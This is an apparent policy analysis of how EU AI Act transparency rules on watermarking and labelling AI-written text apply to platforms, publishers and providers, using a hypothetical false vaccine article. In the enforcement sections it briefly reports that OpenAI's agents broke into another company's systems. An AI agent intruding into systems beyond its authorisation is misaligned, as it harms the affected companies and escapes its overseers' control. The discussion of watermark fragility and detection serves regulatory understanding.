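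To impose a fine, the authority has to prove every part of the violation. Suppose a match makes it 99% likely that AI wrote the vaccine article, and the authority thinks it 70% likely that no editor reviewed it. The chance that both are true, in which case the owner broke the labelling rule, is then about 69%. A better detector could raise that to at most 70%, so the authority would learn more by asking the owner who reviewed the article and how.

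A criminal court needs even more certainty. It usually also has to establish what a particular person did and intended, and a watermark match cannot show that even if it is certainly correct.

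## Labelling AI-written text for readers on platforms

A platform usually has to decide what to do about the vaccine article long before an authority or a court looks at it. Once someone pastes the text into a post, the platform can leave it alone, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. EU law leaves most of this choice to the platform.

### What EU law asks of a platform

The AI Act does not require a platform that only distributes the post to label it, but the European Commission encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people recognise AI content. The post has no label to preserve. The platform would need access to each provider's detector to recognise the text as AI-written by its watermark.

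A platform has duties under the AI Act if its own AI wrote the text. A platform that offers a built-in writing assistant can be the assistant's provider, and if it also publishes AI-written news summaries for all its users, it is presumably a deployer too.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, adds duties for very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). They must identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections. One false article is unlikely to be a systemic risk, but a steady supply of false medical news might be. The Commission expects the marks that AI providers add to their models' output to help platforms find such content.

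Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists measures that these platforms may take. One is to prominently label realistic fake images, audio and video, whether or not someone made them with AI. The measure doesn't cover text, but a platform is free to label AI-written text as well. It could also respond to false medical news in other ways, such as recommending fewer posts from unreliable sources.

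A label does not determine whether the post is legal. Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must process the notice. According to the European Commission, the platform should judge the content only by the laws that determine its legality, such as criminal or copyright law, regardless of any AI label. An article that defamed the vaccine's manufacturer would still be defamatory with a label. An unlabelled false article may be legal, because publishing falsehoods is not generally against the law, though the platform could still remove it under its own terms of use.

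Someone might argue that a missing label alone makes a text illegal, because the Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that does not comply with EU or national law. This argument is stronger against the website article, whose owner may have broken the labelling rule, than against the post, because the person who pasted the text had no duty to label it.

### What platforms do in practice

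Platforms' own rules mostly concern pictures, video and sound. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X require users to disclose realistic synthetic media. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reported in August 2026 that TikTok's systems had labelled more than three billion videos. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that Meta began automatically labelling AI-made images and video in Facebook and Instagram ads in June, and that Reddit has no platform-wide AI policy.

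In July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting low-quality AI content, and it now uses classifiers to recommend such posts less often. This might limit how many people see the vaccine article, but those who do see it would not learn that AI wrote it. If a classifier mistook a person's own writing for such content, that person might never find out why so few people had read it.

Audits show that platforms often fail to label AI content, even in the media their rules cover. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

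The results also depended on which company's tool had made the content. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise them. Two equally honest publishers may therefore get different labels from the same platform because they use different tools.

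Neither audit included text, and there appears to be no comparable public test of how platforms label written posts. Platforms would probably label text less reliably, because a pasted article has no metadata for them to read.

The lack of labels matters especially for health news. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (March 2026) estimated that AI had generated 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Health was the largest topic on both platforms, and the vast majority of the AI-generated items had no label.

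### The EU's visible label

The website's owner, unlike the platform, may have had to label the article. Bontcheva and colleagues provide three free icons for this in the Code. The first combines "AI" with "GENERATED" and is for content made entirely by AI. The second combines "AI" with "MODIFIED" and is for content that AI partly changed. The third shows only "AI", so that publishers can add their own wording or a link to more information.

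A publisher that signs the Code may design its own label instead, as long as readers can recognise it immediately, without clicking on anything or paying sustained attention. The letters "AI" must be equally tall, and a screen reader must be able to find the label. If AI wrote only part of an article, the publisher may label just that part.

The drafters based the icons on user tests in several EU countries. Participants noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The Code gives no sample size or figures but includes a promise to publish the study. The result seems plausible, since "AI" alone could mean anything from a corrected comma to an entirely invented article.

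A label on a publisher's website does not help people who see the text only in a social media post. The European Commission interprets the duty to inform readers by their "first exposure" as applying to each new reader, including someone scrolling through social media. It expects publishers to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example through contracts with their distributors. The Code also encourages platforms that sign it to let publishers add a label when they upload something. Neither measure helps when someone else copies the text without the label.

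The Code encourages signatories to let people report missing labels. Signatories must then review well-founded reports and correct violations without undue delay. If the website's owner had signed the Code, the reader who could not find the recall could use such a channel to report the article without knowing which model wrote it.

The drafters state that the label is meant only to tell readers that AI generated or changed the content, not whether the content is trustworthy. Experiments suggest that many readers still treat the label as information about trustworthiness.

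### Effects on belief and persuasion

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read a news-style article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced readers' interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on their support for it.

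Some of this loss may come from unfamiliarity with AI. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points weaker among them. That implies a drop of roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. The experiment ran in mid-2024, when only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT, so the loss may well be smaller now.

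Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion more directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of it. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

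The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from -1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect, if any. The label also did not significantly change perceived accuracy or readers' willingness to share the message.

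These results apply only imperfectly to the vaccine article. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages, and calling the AI an expert may have offset any distrust. But they chose topics on which people had weak opinions, so a label should have had a good chance of making a difference.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of chatbot advice, found a similar gap between what people think of a source and how much it influences them. It compared three labels with no label among 2,610 people. A basic AI disclosure made no measurable difference. Labels warning that the chatbot was sycophantic slightly reduced trust in it but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

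The experiment closest to the vaccine article gave the most worrying result. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were true and half were false. Randomly chosen posts had a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts.

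Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, but also with a lack of human expertise and accountability, which makes a true explanation less credible. They did not test this explanation. The experiment used only four false posts, and they know of no earlier study that found this pattern. Someone should repeat the experiment in Europe before regulators rely on it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an "AI" label on a false recall notice would make readers more careful.

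Labels seem to affect belief in images too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations and willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11. Some of the labels in this research were blunter than a statement that AI had made the image.

### Trust in the author

Readers may accept a text and still think less of the person who admits to using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the individuals and organisations that did so. The loss of trust was smaller among people with positive views of AI. In a separate study by Rae, people rated labelled text no worse but thought its author was less qualified and had put in less effort.

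Disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust whether or not they had already suspected it, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which reports more than 3,000 participants in total across the 13 experiments. It also cites evidence that readers distrust AI-written content when they believe that some of what they see comes from AI and some does not. Social media feeds fit that description.

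The amount of detail in a label also seems to matter. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people short news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI or a detailed statement. The detailed statement described what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. It reduced trust and made readers less willing to subscribe. The one-line label did neither, but with only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a loss as small as the one in Britain.

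This is a problem for accountability because the detailed statement contained the information a reader would need to complain. About two thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed statement. Most of those who preferred the one-line statement wanted the option to open a fuller explanation, similar to the second layer of information that the Code's drafters hope to add to the EU icon.

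Both disclosures also made readers check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. Participants could spend a token to see which news organisation an article came from, and they believed their tokens were limited. This may be the most useful finding for the vaccine case, since anyone who looked for the source of the recall would find that the health agency had not announced one. The interviews suggest that interest in the topic was the main reason for checking, with trust second.

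### Whether unlabelled text gains credibility

If readers get used to AI labels, they may assume that a text without one is genuine. Similarly, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the ones without warnings.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels on images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them AI-made, and labelled three of the AI images for two thirds of the participants. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels increased belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

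The increase applies to far more posts when labels are rare. If both figures held at any level of coverage, a platform would have to label more than 17% of its AI images to lower average belief in them. The increase for unlabelled AI images alone was smaller, at 0.011, and not statistically significant. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 11%. Instagram's 14% in the March audit lies between the two. The calculation is rough because people who rarely see labels probably draw weaker conclusions from their absence, but it suggests that sparse labelling may achieve very little.

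There appears to be no equivalent test of AI labels on written articles. The inference from a missing label would be especially unreliable for text, because EU law lets private individuals and publishers with editorial review omit it.

### Labels that name the model

No published experiment appears to have compared a label that names the model or provider with one that mentions only AI. Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT in their experiment and acknowledge that readers may have reacted to the brand. They and Gallegos and colleagues leave the comparison to future research. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people may trust AI in general more or less than a particular product.

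The label that named ChatGPT reduced perceived accuracy, while the one that described an "expert AI model" did not. The two studies also differed in their countries, texts and recruitment methods, so comparing them does not show whether the name affected perceived accuracy.

A model's name might help a reader who knows that the model often invents medical facts. Most readers probably don't know this kind of thing, and they might judge the article by their opinion of the company that made the model. Two articles by the same model can differ greatly in quality if an editor has checked only one of them. For a reader who wants a correction, the publisher's name and contact details are more useful.

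### The case for labels and the objections

The best argument for labels is that people have a right to know what they are reading. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that voters who can't tell what they are looking at cannot properly analyse information or hold leaders to account. Labels do inform readers. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. On this view, a label can succeed without making a text less persuasive, because readers may know that a machine wrote an argument and still find it convincing.

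One objection to labels is that a publisher who discloses AI use may lose trust, while a competitor who hides it keeps its readers unless someone finds out. The experiments support this concern, but most of them tested labels on accurate or reviewed text. EU law requires a label only if nobody has reviewed the text or nobody takes editorial responsibility for it, and readers have good reason to be more cautious about such text. A publisher can lawfully avoid this loss of trust by having an editor check the facts, which is better for readers than a label.

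This defence works less well if publishers also label reviewed articles voluntarily. Readers can't tell from an "AI" icon whether an editor has checked the text. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Prajod and colleagues discuss, found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when they were true, apparently because they assumed no human had been involved. The separate "MODIFIED" icon may reduce this misunderstanding, but an article generated by AI and checked by an editor would still get the "GENERATED" icon.

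The objection that labels mislead readers about accuracy is harder to answer. Whether AI wrote a text is a poor guide to whether it is true, and the label reduced belief in accurate text in both the British and the Chinese experiments. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, a study in 27 European countries, found that readers judged 57% of real headlines and 34% of fake ones to be mostly or completely real. The difference by author was much smaller, with 47% of AI-written headlines and 44% of human-written ones judged real. Readers already respond more to what a headline claims than to who wrote it, and a label that draws their attention to the author could make their judgement worse.

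A short label still seems justified for text that no editor has checked, as long as nobody presents it as protection against false news. It reduces trust in the publisher only slightly and may prompt some readers to look for a source. For the vaccine article, a platform could do more by addressing the false claim directly, with a note that the health agency has announced no such recall and a link to the agency's site. The platform could add this note without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

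## Enforcing the rules against providers and publishers

Only a public authority can fine the chatbot's provider or the website's owner, and in the vaccine case the two may fall under different authorities. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other providers and nearly all publishers.

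### Which authority is responsible

Under the amended law in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is solely responsible for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on (a model, such as GPT or Claude, that can do many kinds of task). There are exceptions, including for systems related to certain regulated products. The European Commission explains that the AI Office handles labelling only if the company that supplies the model and the system is also the deployer.

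For the vaccine article, the responsible authority depends on what the employee used:

| Source of the article | Authority for a missing mark | Authority for a missing label |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose provider also built the model | AI Office | National authority |
| A small firm's writing tool that runs on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| An open model that the website's owner runs itself | National authority | National authority |

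The model's name alone does not show whether the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the rules. Text by Claude could come from Anthropic's own chatbot, which is the AI Office's responsibility, or from a small firm's tool, which is not.

National authorities have broad powers on paper. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. The EU's market surveillance regulation also lets them obtain samples under a cover identity, so a provider may not know that one of its customers is a regulator.

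OpenAI also answers to the Commission under the Digital Services Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. He summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at interface, a think tank. Böswald wants the Commission's Digital Services Act team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments.

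### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. EU institutions can face fines of up to €750,000.

A chatbot provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. If the company behind the news-like website had a turnover of €400,000, its maximum fine would be €12,000, or about 11 days' income. This might not deter an owner who earns most of that income from unreviewed articles. It is unclear whether an authority could treat each unlabelled article as a separate violation, which could greatly increase the total fine for a site that publishes 300 a day.

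The European Commission expects authorities to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how well the company cooperated. They may also reduce the fine if the company implemented the Code's commitments. An owner who invented the recall would presumably be fined more than one whose employee forgot the label, but the maximum fine would be the same for both.

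### Which member states have authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a single point of contact on the Commission's list, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The Future of Life Institute counted again in June. Nine countries had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one for approving the bodies that certify high-risk systems:

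- Cyprus
- Denmark
- Finland
- Hungary
- Ireland
- Italy
- Lithuania
- Malta
- Slovenia

Twelve more countries, including Germany, France, Poland and Spain, had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither authority.

Some of these countries may have caught up since June, when Germany's bill was still before parliament and Poland's lower house had just passed one. The count also understates readiness in some cases. Spain was counted as only "partly clear" because it had not settled who would approve the certification bodies, an issue unrelated to AI-written articles. Its market surveillance authority has existed since 2023.

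These gaps affect labelling more than marking, because the AI Office can supervise the largest chatbots from Brussels. In August, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that the AI Office had opened a complaint tool for violations that it alone is responsible for. The reader who could not find the recall could use the tool to complain about a missing watermark in text from a large developer's own chatbot. A complaint about the missing label would have to go to a national authority, if the country had one.

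### Who has signed the Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the provider section. Amazon, Apple and xAI are not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The figure of 103 overstates how many chatbot providers have signed, because companies that only make models or detection tools can sign too.

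A company that has not signed the Code of Practice may still mark its output. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple among the companies Google is working with to promote trust across platforms. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude models, whose text carries Anthropic's watermark no matter who resells the models.

Few news publishers have signed the deployer section. The best known are Lithuanian, such as Delfi, 15min and Lrytas, and a group of Greek news sites has also signed. Most of the other signatories are advertising agencies, consultancies and small technology firms. A website that publishes invented recalls is unlikely to sign.

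### How supervision differs for signatories

Signatories to the Code have the same legal duties and face the same maximum fines as non-signatories, but an authority checks whether a signatory follows the Code and asks a non-signatory to justify its own method.

The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that companies must accept a whole section of the code rather than pick individual commitments, and that a senior executive has to sign. Companies can withdraw later by letter, but then lose the benefits of signing.

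Lighter checks for signatories are a reasonable way to save officials' time, but they give providers an advantage for using a familiar method as well as for using a good one. A non-signatory could face more paperwork than a signatory even if its watermark is better.

### What authorities have done since August

No authority appears to have announced an investigation or a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about enforcement of the marking duty, because providers of chatbots already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. It is slightly stronger evidence about the labelling duty, which has applied for four months.

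The AI Office has been working on other parts of the Act. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

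Officials' strongest statements concern the same problems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, in September, called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into another company's systems, so his answer doesn't show that anyone is checking news sites for labels.

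### A provider that does not mark its output

Suppose first that an authority suspects a chatbot's provider of not marking text. Since the origin of articles found online is uncertain, it is easier to test the chatbot itself:

1. The authority opens an ordinary account in the EU without telling the provider.
2. It generates 20 texts of about 400 tokens each.
3. It runs the provider's detector on the unedited texts.
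4. It runs the same detector on human-written texts of a similar kind, in case the detector flags everything.

Even if the detector finds only 60% of watermarked texts, the chance that it misses all 20 is about 1 in 90 million. A result of zero would therefore show that the provider is not marking these texts or that its detector does not work. Article 50(2) requires both marking and a working means of detection. The test would also reveal partial marking. With a detector that finds 90% of watermarks, the authority would expect about 18 hits if every text were marked and about nine if only half were.

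The authority has to test the product, not just the model. OpenAI's watermark is off by default for developers, so ChatGPT could pass while a writing tool that runs on the same model fails. The test also has to use an EU account, since OpenAI does not watermark ChatGPT's text everywhere.

Model attribution adds very little here, because the authority already knows which system produced the texts. It might suggest which product to test first, or help with past violations, since a test in December cannot show whether the chatbot marked its output in September. But articles from September would be weak evidence, because someone may have edited out the watermark, or a student model with the same style may have written them. The provider's release records would be better evidence.

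The dispute is harder when the watermark exists but is fragile. The authority could change a quarter of the words in 200 generated texts and measure what share the detector still finds. If the rate were 17%, as in OpenAI's published test, a sample of 200 would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum rate, so the provider could argue that nobody does much better.

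An authority could answer this by making the same edits to texts from several providers. If most watermarks survived in 60% of texts and one survived in 17%, the weak one's provider would have trouble defending it as the best that was technically feasible. No authority has published such a comparison. To make one, an authority would need access to every provider's detector. It can demand access from signatories by making a reasoned request, and probably from other providers too.

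Providers outside the EU are harder to punish than those inside it, though authorities can test them just as easily. Developers of general-purpose models generally need a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact. The Act doesn't require this of a foreign firm that only sells a writing tool. If that firm has no office, staff or bank account in the EU, it can ignore a fine. Under the market surveillance regulation, authorities can order restrictions on access to a website only when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, and a missing watermark would rarely qualify.

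The test fails completely for a model that a company runs privately, because the authority cannot open an account to use it. The authority would first have to learn that the private system exists, most likely by investigating what the company publishes.

### A known website that publishes unlabelled text

In the second case, the vaccine article's website gives the owner's name and address in a legal notice. The authority knows whom to ask, so the dispute is about whether AI wrote the article and whether an editor reviewed it.

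For the first question, it does not matter which model wrote the text. If an attribution method cannot decide between GPT and Claude but makes it very likely that one of them wrote the article, an authority that only has to show AI use can rely on that result, even though it does not identify the provider. Confusion between model families, which makes attribution so unreliable in other cases, is therefore not a problem here. However, an ordinary AI detector would serve the same purpose, and a watermark would be better than either.

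Knowing which model wrote a text is more useful if the company insists that a person wrote everything. An authority that has reason to suspect that Claude wrote the text can ask whether the company pays for a Claude subscription, and an invoice would contradict a claim that nobody there uses AI. But the authority could also ask about all of the company's AI subscriptions at once, without identifying the model.

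A well-advised owner would probably admit to using AI and claim that an editor checked the article. The model's name would not help the authority then, because it needs to know who the editor was, what they changed and when. The website's publishing software may record that the article went online 40 seconds after someone pasted it in. Staffing can also cast doubt on the claim, since one editor with 300 articles to publish in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each.

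Checking a sample of the site's articles would provide stronger evidence than disputing one. Suppose an official picks 50 at random and finds that 15 describe events that never happened, which a single phone call would have revealed. An honest editor might miss one or two of these, but missing 15 would be very hard to reconcile with a real review of the facts, whatever the company's written policy says.

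This still leaves a gap for true stories. If the website publishes accurate AI-written summaries of council meetings that nobody has reviewed, a fact check will find no errors. The owner has broken the labelling rule, but its claim that an editor read each summary is hard to disprove. Article 50 has no rule on who must prove that the exception applies. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to demonstrate their compliance, which suggests that an owner cannot simply assert it. But a court might not uphold a fine just because the owner offered no evidence of review.

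A company that runs an open model as a private system under its own name probably owes both the mark and the label. Once the authority knows the company, it can inspect the system's documentation and investigate both duties together. If the article's style matches an open model such as Llama and the text has no watermark, that might prompt the authority to ask about a private system.

The authority also has to show that the use was professional, which the advertising on the vaccine article's site settles.

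### A publisher whom nobody can identify

Suppose instead that the website has no legal notice and the owner registered its domain through a service that hides customers' names. The authority then doesn't know whom to fine, and it may not even know which country's authority should act.

The quickest leads to the website's publisher are still the customer records of its domain registrar and hosting company, and the advertising network's records of whom it pays. Any of these records may be false, but they all concern this particular website. Knowing that the text came from a model used by millions of people is a much less specific lead.

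If these records fail, the model's name can point to a provider with account records. This is the only one of the three cases in which identifying the model could lead to a person whom the authority could not otherwise find. Each step can fail, however. Suppose the chance that the attribution is right is 84%, that the developer is also the provider is 70%, that the provider still has a record of the text is 50%, and that the account leads to a real person is 60%. The chance of success is then

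0.84 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.18

Only the first number resembles a measured result, and the others are guesses. A watermark hit would improve only the first step, so even certainty about the model would raise the total to just 21%. Keeping better records or making them easier to obtain would help more than a better attribution method, though either would reduce privacy.

An 18% success rate may still justify pursuing a site that causes serious harm. At that rate, it is hard to justify pursuing a missing label that carries a maximum fine of a few thousand euros, and the provider may lawfully refuse a request for account data in such a minor case.

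The search can also lead to a private person who earns no income from the site and so probably had no duty under Article 50 to label the text. The authority would then have breached that person's anonymity only to learn that it had no case. It therefore has good reason to look for signs of professional use, such as advertising or paid subscriptions, before requesting account records.

Enforcing the rules against organised deception is harder still. An operator that runs models on its own hardware, as the Russian network Politology decided to do, leaves no records with any provider. If the operator is also outside the EU, a fine is mostly symbolic even after someone identifies the operator.

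### Enforcement outside the EU

China has by far the largest enforcement record. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, regulators had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The campaign had several targets besides missing labels, and the labelling Measures had not yet taken effect. In February 2026, the same regulator reported that platforms had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content.

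These totals do not separate text from images and video, so they don't show how often anyone was punished for an unlabelled text. Platforms do apply the rules to text, since one hid Tang's 200-word post after its detector wrongly flagged it as AI-written. Some of the other removed items may also have been written by people, so counting every removal as a success may overstate how well enforcement works.

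The Chinese campaigns do not depend on identifying models, because platforms can hide a post or suspend an account without knowing which company's system wrote the text. Chinese law also requires platforms to verify users' identities. Most of China's enforcement therefore resembles the case of the known website, with a platform in place of the authority. The EU could match this speed only by accepting many more mistakes and much less anonymity.

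South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. California's disclosure duties do not cover text, so the Attorney General cannot enforce them against AI-written articles.

### Whether the rules can work

The European Commission cites the number of signatories as evidence that the Code is practical, and about half of those who had signed by the end of July were small or new companies. The Commission also planned two task forces where signatories would share and improve their methods. Massin presents Google's signature as a continuation of its existing work on watermarks and metadata. Most large signatories were probably already doing similar work, which helps to explain why they signed so readily. We can therefore learn little from the signatures about companies that would rather not mark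 anything.

Critics doubt that the EU has enough staff to enforce its AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff. By October, the office's AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

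These criticisms are mainly about dangerous models, and the staff who handle those do not necessarily check watermarks. But the criticisms matter for Article 50 because the AI Office has to set priorities. An agency investigating how AI agents broke into other companies' computers can reasonably leave a missing label until later. National authorities, which have most of the responsibility for labels, don't have that reason for delay, although many also supervise other sectors.

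Critics also complain that the rules rely too heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. The same objection applies to the Code's watermark benchmarks, which providers choose themselves, but it is less serious there because an official can check a watermark with an ordinary account and a detector. To check how much computing power a company used, the official would need access to its data centres.

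Small teams could therefore do a lot to enforce the marking rules. If providers gave access to their detectors, software could generate and check 20 texts from each of the 50 most popular chatbots and writing tools, 1,000 in all, within a day or so. Interviewing the editors of 50 websites would take weeks and might still not establish who had read which texts. If authorities have to choose, they should test providers routinely and save labelling investigations for sites that publish many harmful errors.
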